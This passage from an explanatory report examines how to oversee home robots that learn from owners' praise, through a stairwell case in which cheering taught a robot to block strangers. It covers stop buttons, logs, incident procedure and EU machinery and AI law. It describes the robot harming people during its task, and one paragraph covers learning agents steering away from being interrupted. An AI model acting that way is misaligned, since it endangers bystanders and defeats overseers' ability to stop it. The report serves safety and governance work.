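| 4 | The stairs, alone, at agreed hours | |

A complaint would return the robot to stage 2, and an update would return it to stage 3. Under these rules, the courier's complaint would have kept the robot in the flat. Even if nobody had passed the complaint on, the update would have required a buyer to stay beside the robot on the stairs until it passed new tests, and the buyer could have called it back when the mother came up.

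A month without incidents on the stairs is little evidence that the robot is safe, because it meets only about 13 strangers in that time, too few to reveal a rare fault.

The rules also have to be manageable. If the manufacturer sends an update every month and each one requires a month of escorting, the robot will never reach stage 4, and the buyers will soon stop escorting it. A short set of tests after each update would be easier to keep up.

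### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical software face a similar problem, because American law generally requires a new review when they change an approved device significantly. Since December 2022, they have been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the company intends to make;
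2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the company will control the risks.

If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, it might use images from a new scanner to retrain software that reads X-rays, as long as accuracy on a fixed test set stays above an agreed figure. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

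A robot manufacturer could write such a plan for local training. The plan might let households teach the robot places, names, mealtimes and routes, but forbid lessons that make it approach, touch or obstruct people. The manufacturer would then test whether praise could lead the robot to break those rules.

Three buyers can't run a clinical-style test programme, but they could agree on one page with the cooperative:

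- They may teach the robot where things go and how to do chores without asking anybody.
- They need approval before teaching it anything about how to treat people outside the household.
- If it does something new to a stranger, nobody praises it, and whoever saw it tells the other two buyers that day.
- Learning stays off outside the flat.

The cooperative would take the regulator's place, with less expertise but more knowledge of the building.

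The first two rules would not have prevented the accident, because the buyers never planned to teach the robot to stop people and only cheered when it did. The last rule would have helped most. If the robot could not learn on the stairs, their cheering there would have had no effect unless they praised it again at home. Scolding it on the stairs would have had no effect either, so they would have to deal with bad habits by restricting the robot or correcting it in the flat. The rule also depends on the manufacturer providing a way to switch learning off and making clear when it is off.

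### A stop that a stranger can use

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in 2026, a humanoid robot lost its remote connection during a demonstration, fell on its back and kept jerking. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off, according to a columnist for the Indian newspaper Mint. She argues that home robots need a physical switch that cuts power to movement without relying on Wi-Fi, an app or a voice command.

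The Machinery Regulation requires most machines to have a clearly visible emergency stop that people can reach quickly and that works in every operating mode. Releasing it must not restart the machine. The stop must also end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", which is difficult for a robot on two legs. A humanoid uses its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power on a staircase could drop a 30 kg robot onto the person who pressed the button. The robot could kneel before cutting the power, but kneeling takes time, needs working software and is awkward on a step, which is another good reason to keep such robots off the stairs.

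A button on the landing wall might have saved the mother, but one on the robot's body probably wouldn't have, because she was backing away from the robot. The courier had more time, and if he had pressed a button, the robot could have recorded the stop, suspended its learning and alerted the resident in charge. His complaint would then not have depended on one person remembering to tell another. A thief could press the button too, but that is a minor drawback, since the robot shouldn't have the job of catching thieves.

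The robot must not learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose it earns a reward for reaching the landing, and children often press the stop button before it gets there. Some learning rules would make it steer away from children or the button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that certain learning rules, including Q-learning, can in theory ignore the effect of such interruptions, while others need modification. A manufacturer should choose a suitable rule and leave interrupted attempts out of the training data, neither of which a household could check from the outside.

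For machines that move autonomously, the regulation also provides for remote supervision where relevant. A supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run when the supervisory function is off. If these rules applied to the buyers' robot, the supervisor would need a "complete and accurate view" of where it was working, which on a shared staircase could mean pictures of the neighbours.

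### A black box in the home

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously log sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. They argued that robots are unlikely to win public trust without one.

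A socially trained robot needs to record more than an aircraft does, because its past lessons help explain its behaviour. The log should show each reaction the software counted as praise or correction, when it happened, who gave it, and which version of the model resulted. Otherwise investigators could see that the robot moved towards the mother but not which reactions had taught it to do so.

Unlike pilots in a cockpit, however, families eat, argue and undress in front of their robots. Perlo and colleagues warn that anyone who gained access to a robot's data could follow people's movements around the clock. The most useful records, though, are often not the most intimate.

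| Record | What it would show in the stairwell case | Privacy cost | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software versions and updates | Which version was running | Very low | The robot's lifetime |
| Positions, speeds and stops | How often it moved into someone's path | Low on the stairs, higher indoors | A year |
| Praise and corrections | That the buyers rewarded it for blocking the thief | Moderate | As long as the lesson still has an effect |
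| Video and sound | What the courier and the mother actually did | High | A few days, unless somebody reports a problem |

These periods are suggestions, not legal requirements. A reasonable compromise is to record video in a loop, with the robot overwriting old footage unless someone presses the stop button, the robot touches a person, or a resident complains. With a ten-minute loop, the courier's complaint would probably have come too late. A three-day loop would give most people time to complain, but it would also store three days of family life. The robot could run the loop only on the stairs, encrypt the footage, and require both a buyer and the resident in charge to unlock it. Neither could then browse the footage alone, though a buyer who feared a claim could refuse to unlock it.

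The Machinery Regulation requires two kinds of log. One records interventions and the versions of safety software, and must be kept for five years after each upload. The other applies to self-evolving machines. It records the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and must be kept for one year after collection. Both are "exclusively" for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so the regulation gives the mother no right to see them. Product liability law may help her get evidence in court. Neither log has to include praise. If the buyers praised the robot in its first month, a one-year log would no longer go back that far when she fell 13 months later.

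### After an incident

Once somebody has looked after the injured person, the overseers should go through the following steps in order:

1. *Stop the robot and its learning.* The buyers should also disconnect it from the internet so that an automatic update cannot replace the software.
2. *Save a copy.* It should include the parameters, stored notes, software version and logs, and somebody other than the buyers and the manufacturer should hold a second copy.
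3. *Replay the scene,* as in the earlier example, with and without the household's training.
4. *Tell people.* The injured person should hear within days what the overseers know and what they don't. The residents, the insurer and the manufacturer need to know too.
5. *Repair, restrict or withdraw the robot,* and test it again before it returns to the stairs.

Evidence is easy to destroy by accident. Suppose the buyers scold the robot twice after the fall, and its software counts each scolding as a reward of 0 for blocking the visitor. The estimate for blocking her drops from 0.39 to 0.31 and then to 0.25, below the threshold of 0.3. An investigator who copied the software the next morning would get a version that lets her pass instead of the one that blocked her.

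Repairs need as much testing as the original training. Even if the repaired robot lets the visitor through in all 100 replays, the true rate of blocking could still be almost 3%. The investigator should also test it with other visitors, because the repair may have fixed only that one scene. Restoring a copy from before the thief's visit would be more certain, but the robot would lose everything it had learned since. If neither works well enough, the robot can stay in the flat.

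Overseers should start the procedure after a near miss rather than wait for an injury. They could have replayed the courier's encounter weeks before the mother's visit and found the same habit. All of this requires the manufacturer to let people freeze, copy and replay its software. If it doesn't, the buyers can still switch the robot off and keep their notebook, but an investigator may never learn why it moved.

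If the manufacturer has reason to believe that a machine does not comply with the Machinery Regulation, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the machine. If the machine also presents a risk, the manufacturer must inform the national authorities. Where necessary, the manufacturer must keep a register of complaints.

### When the European rules apply

The Machinery Regulation may not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, but it does not define "household appliance". A robot sold to fold laundry at home seems to be such an appliance, though the same robot seems less likely to qualify when sold to a care home, because it is then not intended for domestic use.

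The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" either. But it refers to behaviour as well as logic, and stored notes can change a robot's behaviour even if its parameters stay the same. A manufacturer would therefore have a weak argument for claiming that a robot which only stores notes does not evolve.

A manufacturer needs an outside body to assess the learning parts of a machine only if they perform a safety function, such as detecting people to avoid a collision. If learning affects only chores and manners, the company can generally assess the machine itself. This rule has the good effect of encouraging manufacturers to keep learning away from the safety controller. But a robot's habit of standing in front of strangers comes from its manners, so an outside body might never examine it.

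Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that human overseers of a high-risk AI system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and remain aware that they may tend to trust it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Judged by this list, the buyers could stop their robot but did not understand how it learned. The article does not mention stopping or reversing the system's learning. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output affects what it learns next, but does not give overseers a way to intervene.

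The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removes machinery from the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including those of Article 14, to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, reports that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

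| Date | What applies to machinery |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with its rules on learning, stops and logs |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements matching the AI Act's, including human oversight |

The matching requirements may not help much on the stairs, because a manufacturer could describe learning from praise as a convenience. They will cover AI that counts as high-risk, either because it is a safety component or because the machine itself is a high-risk AI system. Under a recital in the Omnibus, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and software meant solely for assistance, automation or convenience does not count.

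The Omnibus also lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must match. They include quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A care home might therefore have a robot that someone can oversee, but no duty under these rules to appoint that person.

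If a wireless home robot counts as a household appliance, the EU's rules on radio equipment apply to it instead. Those rules are still directly linked to the AI Act, but a product becomes high-risk by this route only if it needs an outside assessment. Manufacturers of radio equipment can often assess their own products, so such a robot might escape both sets of oversight rules.

### Technical standards

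Laws of this kind leave many details to technical standards. If a manufacturer follows a standard the EU has officially recognised, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Autonomy Global (2026), in a commentary for companies that use robots, notes that courts, insurers and business partners may treat other standards as a benchmark even where no law makes them binding. It also warns that safeguards adequate when a robot started work can become inadequate as its tasks and surroundings change.

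The main international standard for robots in homes and care settings is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that help people move or carry them. ISO has been working on a revision that extends the standard to service robots more generally. The 2014 edition predates robots that combine language models with lessons from their owners, so it would be a poor guide to how far the effects of praise may spread through a robot's behavior.

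Stopping a humanoid can make it lose its balance and fall. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep themselves upright. It should help overseers stop a robot safely, but it addresses workplaces, where employers can train staff and fence off areas. The cooperative can't fence off the stairs, and a visiting mother has had no training.

China published a standards framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI in 2026. It covers everything from computing and components to complete robots and their uses, with a separate part on safety and ethics. Such a framework mainly sets out which standards experts should write and how they fit together. It could matter a good deal in Europe, because many humanoids come from Chinese companies. But it does not by itself require a manufacturer to separate learning from acting or to let a household check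 an update.

### What reaches a private trainer

Almost every duty in these European rules falls on businesses. The manufacturer must set the limits, assess the risks of learning, provide the stop and the logs, and correct or recall machines that don't comply. Importers and distributors must check some of this work and act on problems they find.

The three buyers have none of these duties. The Machinery Regulation treats a person who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer, but exempts non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use. Training would seldom count as a substantial modification anyway, because the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must require new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. Teaching a robot to block strangers, for example, creates a risk that a guard rail would not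 fix. The AI Act's duties for users of AI systems also do not apply to personal, non-professional use.

Because a care home's staff train the robot as part of their work, the exemption for private users would not protect the home if that training ever amounted to a substantial modification. The home also has duties to its employees and patients under other laws.

So the buyers can break every rule in the staged table without violating the Machinery Regulation or the AI Act. Their legal reason to be careful is that an injured person could sue them. Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation allows each country to set its own rules to protect people when others use machines. A government could therefore require the keeper of a heavy learning robot to register it, report injuries, and retest it after major updates before letting it into shared spaces.
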